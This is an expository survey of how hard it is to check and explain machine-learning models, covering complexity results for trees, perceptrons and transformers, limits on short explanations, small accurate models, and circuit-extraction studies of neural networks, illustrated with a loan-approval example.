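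This result differs from the earlier table, where some queries are fast for rule sets, because Audemard and colleagues require each query to work for refusals as well as approvals. A computer can quickly produce an approved application from a list of approval rules. To produce a refused one, it has to find an application that no rule covers, which is as hard as the validity query.

Suppose the lender has one rule that refuses everyone outside certain postcodes, and many other refusal rules that don't mention postcodes. If the other rules already refuse everybody, the postcode rule has no effect, so an inspector who sees "postcode" in a rule can't conclude that it affects anyone. If the other rules leave even one applicant unrefused, that person's postcode decides the outcome. To find out whether postcode matters, a computer must therefore find out whether the other rules refuse every possible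 applicant. This is the validity query again, which is why the postcode question is hard.

A forest of very simple trees can be just as hard to check. Suppose an applicant must meet k requirements, each with several alternatives, such as "a salary or a guarantor". Audemard and colleagues build one small tree for each requirement and add k − 1 trees that always vote to refuse. Approval needs a majority, which is k of the 2k − 1 votes, so the forest approves only people who meet all k requirements. Each tree is easy to understand, but checking whether the forest can approve anybody means solving the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, to find out whether all the requirements can be met together.

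With a single tree, a computer can check whether postcode ever affects a decision by comparing paths. It pairs each path that ends in approval with each path that ends in refusal, and looks for a field other than postcode on which the two require different answers. If some pair has no such field, two applicants who differ only in postcode can get different decisions. Otherwise, postcode never matters. A tree with 500 approval paths and 500 refusal paths needs at most 250,000 comparisons.

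These are worst-case results, and Audemard and colleagues call for experiments on how hard the queries are in practice. With the lender's 20 inputs, a computer can try every possible application. The difference between formats matters only when there are too many inputs to do this.

### A points system compared with a tree

The advantage of trees depends on the question. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares FBDDs, which include decision trees, with perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, much like a points-based credit score. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network that passes such sums through several layers. The paper's questions all concern individual decisions, and two of them are about sufficient reasons, which are sets of answers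 that guarantee the decision.

| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these answers a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some answers are blank, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

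Every entry other than "fast" is slow in the sense defined earlier. Complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still. The multilayer network is never easier than the other two models, and it is harder than the FBDD on every question.

Neither FBDDs nor perceptrons are better overall. With a perceptron, a computer can rank an applicant's answers by how much each contributes to the decision, take the top k, and test whether they are enough to guarantee it. If the policy approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, and an applicant meets 13, any 11 of those 13 are a sufficient reason for approval, and no smaller set is. The one-line inequality for this policy is far shorter than any decision tree for it, and in this case the shorter description also makes the smallest sufficient reason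 easier to find. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

Approvals are easier to count for an FBDD than for a perceptron. With unequal weights, counting a perceptron's approvals is like counting all the sets of objects that fit within a weight limit, which is #P-complete. The difficulty may be small in practice. Barceló and colleagues show that counting takes time polynomial in the numerical values of the weights, so it is quick if the lender awards a few whole points per answer. Even with large weights, a fast method can approximate the count as closely as the user likes. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks.

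Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depths whose weights have few digits. The problem is to decide whether changing at most k answers can reverse a network's decision, when k is small. Under an assumption about a finer scale of complexity classes, this is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. They don't claim that query time is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers define by what people understand, and they acknowledge that their rankings depend on the choice of queries.

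### Checking a transformer means unfolding it

The most succinct descriptions in the previous section, hard-attention transformers, are also the hardest to check. A computer can find out whether a finite automaton accepts any string at all by following the transitions from the starting state, visiting each state at most once. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the same question for transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Unlike the "slow" entries in the tables above, this result doesn't depend on P and NP being different, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably need exponential memory.

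The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player has a set of square tiles with a number on each side, and must cover a floor with 2^N columns and any number of rows so that touching sides match. The puzzle is known to be EXPSPACE-complete. For any such puzzle, Bergsträßer and colleagues build a transformer that reads a proposed layout and accepts it only if every tile fits. The transformer stays small because it uses the short column labels described earlier. It accepts some string if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method for answering the question about transformers could also be used to decide whether the puzzle has a solution. An obvious way to search for one is to build the floor row by row, with 2^N tiles in each row.

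Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete. It can't be easier than the first question, because comparing a transformer with one that rejects everything answers that question.

Bergsträßer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the compactness of the description, which forces any method to unfold the larger structure behind it. Converting the transformer into an automaton moves much of this work into the conversion but doesn't avoid it. Checking an automaton takes little time per state, but the equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Under standard assumptions, any method that works directly on the transformer also needs doubly exponential time.

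Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode the enormous counters in the proof and are therefore easier to verify. They have a lower upper bound on the difficulty of verification for one restricted class, in which every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost. They also note that tools for verifying simpler feed-forward networks have improved substantially, while verifying transformers remains largely out of reach.

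### Redundant conditions in a tree

People often explain a decision tree's decision by giving the path the applicant follows through the tree, but this path can contain conditions that don't affect the outcome. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a small example with four inputs. The lender could use it as a policy of approving anyone who has both a salary and a clean payment record, or both a guarantor and a deposit. Standard tree-learning software produces seven paths for this policy.

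| Path through the tree | Decision | Conditions left after removing redundant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, clean record | Approve | Salary, clean record |
| Salary, missed payment, guarantor, deposit | Approve | Guarantor, deposit |
| Salary, missed payment, guarantor, no deposit | Refuse | Missed payment, no deposit |
| Salary, missed payment, no guarantor | Refuse | Missed payment, no guarantor |
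| No salary, guarantor, deposit | Approve | Guarantor, deposit |
| No salary, guarantor, no deposit | Refuse | No salary, no deposit |
| No salary, no guarantor | Refuse | No salary, no guarantor |

The second path lists a missed payment among the reasons for approving a loan. A computer removes such conditions by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the rest still conflict with every path to the opposite decision. If they don't, it puts the condition back.

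For the second path, the computer first drops "salary" and then "missed payment". Each of the four refusal paths contains either "no guarantor" or "no deposit", so all four still conflict with the remaining conditions. If the computer then drops "guarantor", only "deposit" is left, which is compatible with the refusal path "salary, missed payment, no guarantor", so it restores "guarantor". It restores "deposit" for a similar reason. Across the whole tree, five of the seven paths contain redundant conditions, and removing them reduces the total number of conditions from 21 to 14.

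The tree contains no unnecessary tests, so making it smaller would not solve the problem. The redundancy can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. For example, the fraud alert uses the same policy with 20 pairs instead of two. If a tree tests the pairs in turn and only the last pair matches, the path can contain 40 conditions, although that pair is enough to trigger the alert.

A later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), proves that this redundancy is unavoidable for some policies. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs. Whatever order a tree checks the signs in, it must have a path on which the first 19 are absent and the last is present. That path has 20 conditions, but the last one alone guarantees refusal.

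Izza and colleagues also measured redundancy in trees that two learning programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, produced from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained redundant conditions. The figures varied widely between datasets. On the "lending" dataset, the Interpretable AI tree had only 23 paths, but 73% of them contained redundant conditions. These paths covered 80% of all possible inputs, and on average 25% of their conditions were unnecessary. On two other datasets, the trees had two and four paths and no redundant conditions.

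Software that searches for the best small tree can still produce redundant conditions. In published examples of such trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained them. One path in a tree for the game noughts and crosses had five conditions, of which two were enough. Removing the redundancy is quick, taking an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

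The method finds a minimal reason, meaning one from which no condition can be dropped, but not necessarily the shortest one. Suppose the lender approves anyone who owns a home, and anyone who has both a salary and a guarantor. If the tree tests salary and guarantor first, an applicant with all three gets a two-condition path, and neither condition can be dropped. Home ownership alone would have been enough, but it isn't on the path. A computer can find a minimal reason in a tree quickly, but finding the shortest one is NP-complete.

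Some decisions have no short reason. For the parity of 20 inputs, every reason must include all 20. But many policies with enormous trees have short reasons for individual decisions. The tree for the fraud alert has more than a million leaves, too many for a person to read. A computer that has the tree can still reduce the path for any alert, even a path with 40 conditions, to a single pair of matching reports.

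## How much error must a readable explanation accept?

When an exact explanation is too long to read, its author can shorten it and accept some errors. For some functions, every short explanation is barely more accurate than guessing. Other functions have an exact explanation of a few lines, so errors arise only when the author hasn't found it. A lender can also avoid the problem by making its decisions with a small, readable model. On many tables of data, such a model is as accurate as a larger one or nearly so, but on some it is much less accurate.

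### The smallest error at a given length

Rao defines an error function ε_f(k) as the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve for a model f. Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, K. As k grows, this error can only fall or stay the same.

If the model answers yes or no, the worst-case error is 0 for an exact explanation and 1 for any other, whether it is wrong once or always. The worst-case version of ε_f(k) therefore stays at 1 until k reaches the model's complexity, K(f), and then drops to 0.

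Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation noticeably simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the model f. If an explanation g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The theorem does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether those inputs matter.

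### Functions with no good short explanation

Rao also has a result about average error for random functions. Suppose someone fills in the lender's table of 1,048,576 answers by tossing a coin for each. An explanation chosen in advance will match about half of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such counts differ from their average, the probability that it matches at least three quarters is at most e^(−2^n/8) for n inputs, or e^(−131,072) for the lender's 20 inputs.

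There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits, so the probability that any of them succeeds is less than 2^(k+1) times this figure. For k = 100,000, this bound is below e^(−61,000). By the same calculation, a shorter explanation of 1,000 bits, enough for nearly 190 conditions, will almost certainly be right on no more than 52% of applications.

Rao states that the error is at least 1/4 for every explanation up to roughly 2^n − n bits long, which is almost the whole table. The proof supports this only up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, or 189,000 bits for the lender, and the claim is false for some longer explanations. For example, an explanation that stores 60% of the answers and gives the remaining applications whichever answer is more common among them needs only about 630,000 bits and is wrong on at most 20% of all applications. The conclusion about short explanations still holds,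 but it applies to random functions, and trained models are not random functions.

### Smooth functions with many inputs

Many models return a number, such as a credit score between 0 and 1, which changes gradually as the inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the inputs by a distance t changes the output by at most L × t. To explain such a function, Rao scales each of its d inputs to run from 0 to 1, divides the input space into a grid of small cubes, and records the function's value at the centre of each. Keeping the error below δ takes about (L√d / 2δ)^d cubes. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the grid needs 5 cubes for one input, 10,000 for four, and 6.6 × 10^20 for sixteen.

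This growth is exponential in the number of inputs, but it is only an upper bound, so another explanation may be much shorter. For example, the average of 16 inputs is 1-Lipschitz and has an exact one-line explanation. Rao also gives a lower bound of about L / 2^(k/d) on the worst-case error and concludes from it that exponential growth is unavoidable. But solving for k gives only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d and comes to 53 bits in the example with 16 inputs. The bound also can't hold for every Lipschitz function, because a constant function has an exact explanation of a few bits.

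A different counting argument does prove that, for some smooth functions, explanation length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we divide the space of 16 inputs into 4^16 cubes and give the function either a bump or a dent of height 0.125 at the centre of each. Any two different patterns differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each of the 2^(4^16) patterns therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these need about 4^16 (4.3 billion) bits. Trained models may or may not resemble these functions, but a credit score that rises steadily with income does not.

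Real inputs also tend to fill only a small part of the space. Rao shows that if 1,000 inputs vary together so that they effectively have 10 dimensions, the exponent in the upper bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

### How much shorter are local explanations?

A local explanation has to match the model only near one input. At any given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no larger than the best global one's, because the global explanation can also be used locally. Rao also claims that, within a distance r of the input, the length needed grows only with log(Lr/δ).

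The claim is correct when r is at most δ/L. The explanation is then a single number, such as "every application this similar scores 0.62, give or take 0.1", which is accurate but gives the applicant no reason for the score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the neighbourhood into smaller balls and assumes that a short program returns the right value for each ball. It doesn't count the bits needed to store those values, so it doesn't prove the claim.

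If every decision has a short local explanation in the form of a sufficient reason, the whole model can't be enormous. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) prove in *Interpretable DNFs* that when every decision, whether approval or refusal, has a sufficient reason of at most k conditions, at most k^k rules are needed to describe all the approvals, however many inputs the model has. That limit is 27 rules for k = 3 and 3,125 for k = 5.

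Every approval rule must contradict at least one of the k conditions in any given reason for refusal, because otherwise an applicant could satisfy both the rule and the reason. At least 1/k of the approval rules must therefore share a particular condition. The same argument applies within that group, and after k rounds the shared conditions make up a complete rule, so only one rule is left. There were therefore at most k^k approval rules at the start.

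Neither the fraud alert nor parity meets this requirement for small k, because some of their decisions have no short reason.

### What Kolmogorov complexity leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function and doesn't depend on how the function is written. The one-line program for parity and the list of 524,288 rules describe the same function, so they have the same complexity, although a person can read only one of them. Low complexity therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is readable or, as with the five-state Turing machines, that it runs quickly.

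High complexity is more informative than low complexity. If the shortest program for a function is too long to read, so is any exact rule set for it, apart from the fixed length of the code that translates rules into a program.

However, a large model isn't necessarily complex, because the number of weights sets only an upper limit on complexity. A network with a billion weights that has learned the parity of 20 inputs computes a function that fits on one line. Rao first uses the size of a network as an upper limit on its complexity, but later treats the two as nearly equal to derive a trade-off between model size and error. That step fails for any highly compressible network.

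### The regulatory impossibility theorem

Rao's best-known conclusion is that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. In the proof, unrestricted capabilities mean that a model's Kolmogorov complexity can be as high as its developer likes. An explanation is interpretable if its complexity is below some human limit, and its error is the worst-case error over all inputs. If the model's complexity is above the human limit, the gap theorem implies that any interpretable explanation is wrong on at least one input.

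The first premise equates capability with complexity, but a one-line program that multiplies numbers of any length is far better at arithmetic than any person. Under the third, a single mistake on a yes-or-no decision counts as the largest possible error. For a model that returns a score, Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which may be negligible. This bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, although Rao argues that it exceeds any negligible level once the model is complex enough. The proof establishes only that if a regulator allows models whose behaviour has no short exact description, it can't also demand a short exact description of every model.

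*The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary for people who prepare evidence that AI systems are safe to use, presents Rao's theorem as a limit that no future method can remove. It also points out that the explanation and the model may disagree only on inputs the system doesn't meet in practice. An explanation of a model that reads retinal scans might fail only on combinations of measurements that can't occur in an eye. The errors could start to matter if the inputs change, for example because the system is used on a new group of patients or an attacker looks for inputs where the explanation fails.

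Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, replace Rao's premise about capability with a condition on performance. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a model gives output y for input x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. They prove that, apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of an exact explanation ≥ C(y|x)

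The explanation gives the model's output probabilities for x, and another −log₂ Q(y|x) bits are enough to identify y using those probabilities. The explanation and the extra bits together describe y, so their combined length can't be much shorter than y's shortest description. A model that performs well gives high probability to the right outputs, so few extra bits are needed, and the explanation must be long if those outputs are complex.

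The inequality is most useful for long outputs such as text. A yes-or-no answer can always be described in a few bits, so the inequality sets no useful limit on the lender's explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only completely faithful explanations and ignores running time. They conclude that explanations of large models should cover the behaviour that matters for a particular use and can contain errors elsewhere.

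### An error that a million tests would miss

An explanation can also be wrong even when a short exact one exists. Suppose the lender's model has 40 yes-or-no inputs and approves anyone with a salary, a clean payment record and a deposit. It also approves one particular combination of all 40 answers, in which the applicant has no salary. An explanation that gives only the three-condition rule is wrong on one of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible applications.

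If all applications are equally likely, the average error is about 0.0000000001%, while the worst-case error is 100%. An inspector who tries a million random applications has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exception. Testing every application at a million a second would take nearly 13 days. If the exception depended on 80 inputs, the same test would take about 38 billion years.

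Once the inspector knows the exception, one extra rule with 40 conditions makes the explanation exact. Together, the two rules contain 43 conditions and fit easily on a page. Rao's error function describes the best explanation that exists, whether or not anyone can find it, so it is zero at a readable length. The difficulty is finding the exception, and allowing a longer explanation would not make it easier to find.

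The average also depends on who submits the applications. Someone who knows the pattern can use it every time, and the three-condition rule will then be wrong about all their applications. Even a proved lower bound on the model's average agreement with the rule would not rule out the exception.

### When a small model is accurate enough

A lender that makes its decisions with a readable model has no explanation error, because the model is its own explanation. But a readable model may predict outcomes such as repayment less accurately than an unreadable one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that this gap disappears for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, where people with identical recorded details can have different results. If 80% of applicants who give the same answers repay, no model can be right about more than 80% of them, and predicting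 repayment for all of them already reaches that limit.

Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac. Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data, and a points-based scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from old, unreliable records. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped correct the data.

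Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues explain these results through the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists. Roughly, the set must be large enough to contain a neighbourhood of similar functions, and every such neighbourhood must contain a simple function.

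According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noisy data makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another, so complex models perform worse on new data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are near-optimal. In calculations on 14 datasets, the share of near-optimal decision trees fell as the permitted depth rose from one test to seven.

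*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives noise-free labels that follow a complicated rule as an example where the argument may not apply. Parity is an extreme case, because any tree that tests at most five of the 20 inputs on each path is right on exactly half of all applications. These trees are all equally accurate, but none is useful. A large number of equally good small trees is therefore reassuring only if the best of them is as accurate as the larger models. Rudin also excludes image and language tasks, where the input usually determines the right answer and very large networks are much more accurate.

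#### What the measurements show

Small trees appear to lose accuracy partly because the usual programs search poorly, choosing one test at a time and never reconsidering it. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which trees built this way were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate on average than the best possible trees, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. The paper's own method is often more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods and loses very little accuracy. It was tested mainly on trees with at most five tests on a path, which limits them to 32 leaves.

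Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, search for sets of good trees of this depth. They penalise each leaf, so in their main timing tests an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 2% of the data. On a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, their program took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours. On two datasets, it found over a million trees that scored better than the best tree from an earlier approximate method. A lender could search such a set for a tree that avoids a particular input. These comparisons are between small trees, so they don't show how much accuracy a larger model would add.

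*XNNTab* (2025) compares small-model methods with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees. The table shows the results for seven datasets, using the paper's abbreviations. The score is macro F1, where 1 is perfect. It combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better of the other two |
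|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| CH | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |

The lead is under 0.04 on four datasets but nearly 0.2 on GE, and a better search probably couldn't close a gap that large. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.634 on GE, almost the same as XGBoost. So the tree and the logistic regression scored low on GE because of the limits of their formats, not because of noise.

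*TT-Sparse* (2026) also found that small trees can lose accuracy. In its comparison of rule-learning methods on 28 datasets, GOSDT, a program from Rudin's group that searches for the best sparse tree, often produced the smallest rules but frequently performed worse than its competitors. Other tree formats may suit particular tasks better. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) requires the predicted risk to fall from one leaf to the next, so that the highest-risk cases come first. On clinical data and public benchmarks, these trees matched or outperformed other interpretable models, including rule lists with the same requirement.

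A lender can also use a small model for only some of its decisions. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that answer the cases they handle well and pass the rest to a black box. It compares them on 13 datasets with decision lists that do the same. It found no evidence that either method was more accurate when both were carefully tuned and answered the same share of cases. On the three largest datasets, their accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The tree explains its own decisions exactly, but the cases it passes on need a separate explanation.

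None of these accuracy figures measures how well a small model explains a large one. If a tree and a network each predict repayment correctly for 80% of applicants, they can disagree about as many as 40% of them, which happens when they make no mistakes on the same people. An inspector can therefore cite the tree's accuracy to argue for replacing the network, but has to measure its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, before using it to explain the network's decisions.

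## How long are the rules, circuits and programs extracted from trained networks?

Some small networks have exact or nearly exact descriptions that fit on a page. For large language models, researchers have produced only partial descriptions, most of which cover a single response or one simple task. The measured lengths depend on the extraction method as well as the network, so a network with a long description may also have a shorter one.

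### Exact circuits for digit classifiers

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, convert small neural networks into Boolean circuits that give the same output for every input. In these networks, every input is 0 or 1, and each neuron is a perceptron that computes a yes-or-no function. Shi and colleagues write each neuron's function as an OBDD, connect the OBDDs in the same way as the neurons, and convert the result into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An SDD is a restricted kind of d-DNNF that can be exponentially shorter than an OBDD.

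Their main example is a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white 16 × 16 pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. The SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and gives the same answer as the network on all 2^256 possible images. It is much longer than the network, which has only 25 weights and thresholds. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image and one 2 × 2 filter over the results, then combines the nine remaining values in a final neuron.

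The longer description makes it easier to answer questions about the network. Shi and colleagues used it to analyze one image of a 0 and found that if three of its pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels show. When they filled in the other pixels to draw a 1, the network still classified it as a 0.

A network's random starting weights can also change the length. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, with different starting weights, to distinguish 1s from 2s. One had an accuracy of 98.18% and an SDD of 1,298 nodes, and the other had an accuracy of 96.93% and an SDD of 203 nodes. Averaged over all possible images, reversing the answer took 3.62 pixel changes for the network with the smaller SDD and 11.77 for the other.

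The size of a neuron's OBDD also depends on the precision of its weights. If the n weights are whole numbers, the OBDD needs at most about n × W nodes, where W is the total size of the weights and the threshold. Decimal weights can be scaled up to whole numbers, but each extra digit of precision then multiplies W, and therefore this bound, by about ten. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguished 0s from 1s. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding the weights therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on this task, but the resulting diagram exactly describes the rounded neuron and may disagree with the original.

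### Formulas and automata for the same network

*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) compares two kinds of description of the same recurrent networks. Its program, LEXR, produces a temporal logic formula that explains which strings a network accepts, while an earlier method produces a finite automaton. A formula's size is its number of distinct parts. For example, "the string contains an a and contains a b" has size 5, because its parts are "a", "b", "contains an a", "contains a b" and the whole statement.

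The user first chooses a region of inputs, such as all strings that contain a b. LEXR finds the shortest formula that fits the examples collected so far and tests it on random strings, 74 in the first round and more in each later one. If the formula and the network disagree on a string, LEXR adds that string to the examples and searches again. If they agree on every test, it stops. This gives 95% confidence that the formula disagrees with the network on fewer than 5% of strings drawn in the same way, so rare exceptions may remain. If LEXR has not finished after 400 seconds, it returns its latest formula without this guarantee.

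The table gives averages over 250 runs. Fidelity is the share of test strings on which the explanation matches the network's behaviour in the region.

| What the network learned to accept | Region | Formula size | Formula fidelity | Automaton states | Automaton fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings containing a | All strings | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Strings containing a | Strings containing b | 5.0 | 100% | 27.3 | 98.5% |
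| Strings containing ab | Strings containing c | 6.9 | 56.9% | 43.7 | 99.0% |

The formulas look far shorter than the automata in large part because of the extraction methods. An automaton needs only four states to record whether it has seen an a and whether it has seen a b, so a better method could have returned four states instead of the 27 in the second row. In another test, the region contained no strings, so a one-state automaton that rejects everything would have been correct. The method returned 81 states on average, with a fidelity of 44.7%.

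In the last row, the formula is short because LEXR ran out of time. A formula of size 8 and an automaton with six states would both have been correct, but each method usually failed to find its correct answer. An auditor who compared only the sizes would have chosen the formula, which was wrong on more than 40% of strings.

Ghosh and Neider also tested a network that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. LEXR's formulas had 100% fidelity in nine of 12 regions. In the other three, LEXR ran out of time and its formulas averaged 54%. No formula was larger than size 8, while the automata averaged at least 44 states in every region. The automata were more accurate in three regions.

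An explanation of the task can differ from an explanation of the network trained on it. Another network was trained on the rule "every a comes directly before a b" and made no mistakes on its test set, but LEXR's random tests found that it accepted a string that broke the rule. The short rule therefore did not describe the network exactly, and LEXR returned a longer formula.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

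*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw the steps that lead from one prompt to a large language model's next token, which is a word or part of a word. The drawing, called an attribution graph, is a local explanation because each graph explains only one prompt.

Besides attention, a transformer contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position in the text. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

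To draw the graph, the researchers replace the MLPs with these features. They add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original model, and hold the attention pattern fixed at its values for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of the activity of earlier nodes. An edge's weight is its source's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

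Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, a program makes all weights positive and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

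Ameisen and colleagues show how pruning affects the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes and pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
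| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Raising the score from 0.70 to 0.87 makes the graph more than four times as large. The score doesn't measure how often the explanation predicts the model's output. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the model was at least 80% confident.

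Researchers usually simplify the pruned graph further by manually grouping similar features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, do this for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. However, the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and many smaller influences that the simplified version omits.

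Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When it works, a trained person can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up experiments take longer. Anthropic says that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours, and that the method would need to improve to cover the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning.

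Some failures come from holding attention fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar gap for multiple-choice questions, where the graph traces the answer "B" to the text after option B but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

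A short description can also match a model's outputs when the mechanism that produces them is long. For two-digit addition, the expression `a + b` matches the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 possible sums. The model computes 36 + 59 along several paths. One uses the 6 and 9 to get the final digit, 5, others estimate the total, and together they produce 95. In the 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of such sums right, Ameisen and colleagues mapped 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. An inspector who only needs to predict the answers can use `a + b`, but it would be a false account of the model's internal steps.

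### Networks trained to have small circuits

Developers can train a network to be easier to describe, instead of searching for a short description after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

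The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. To find it, they trained an on-off switch for every node, and a node that was switched off gave its average output regardless of the input. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

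The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened and another records its type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit's nine edges explain what the parts do on this task but may leave out what they do elsewhere.

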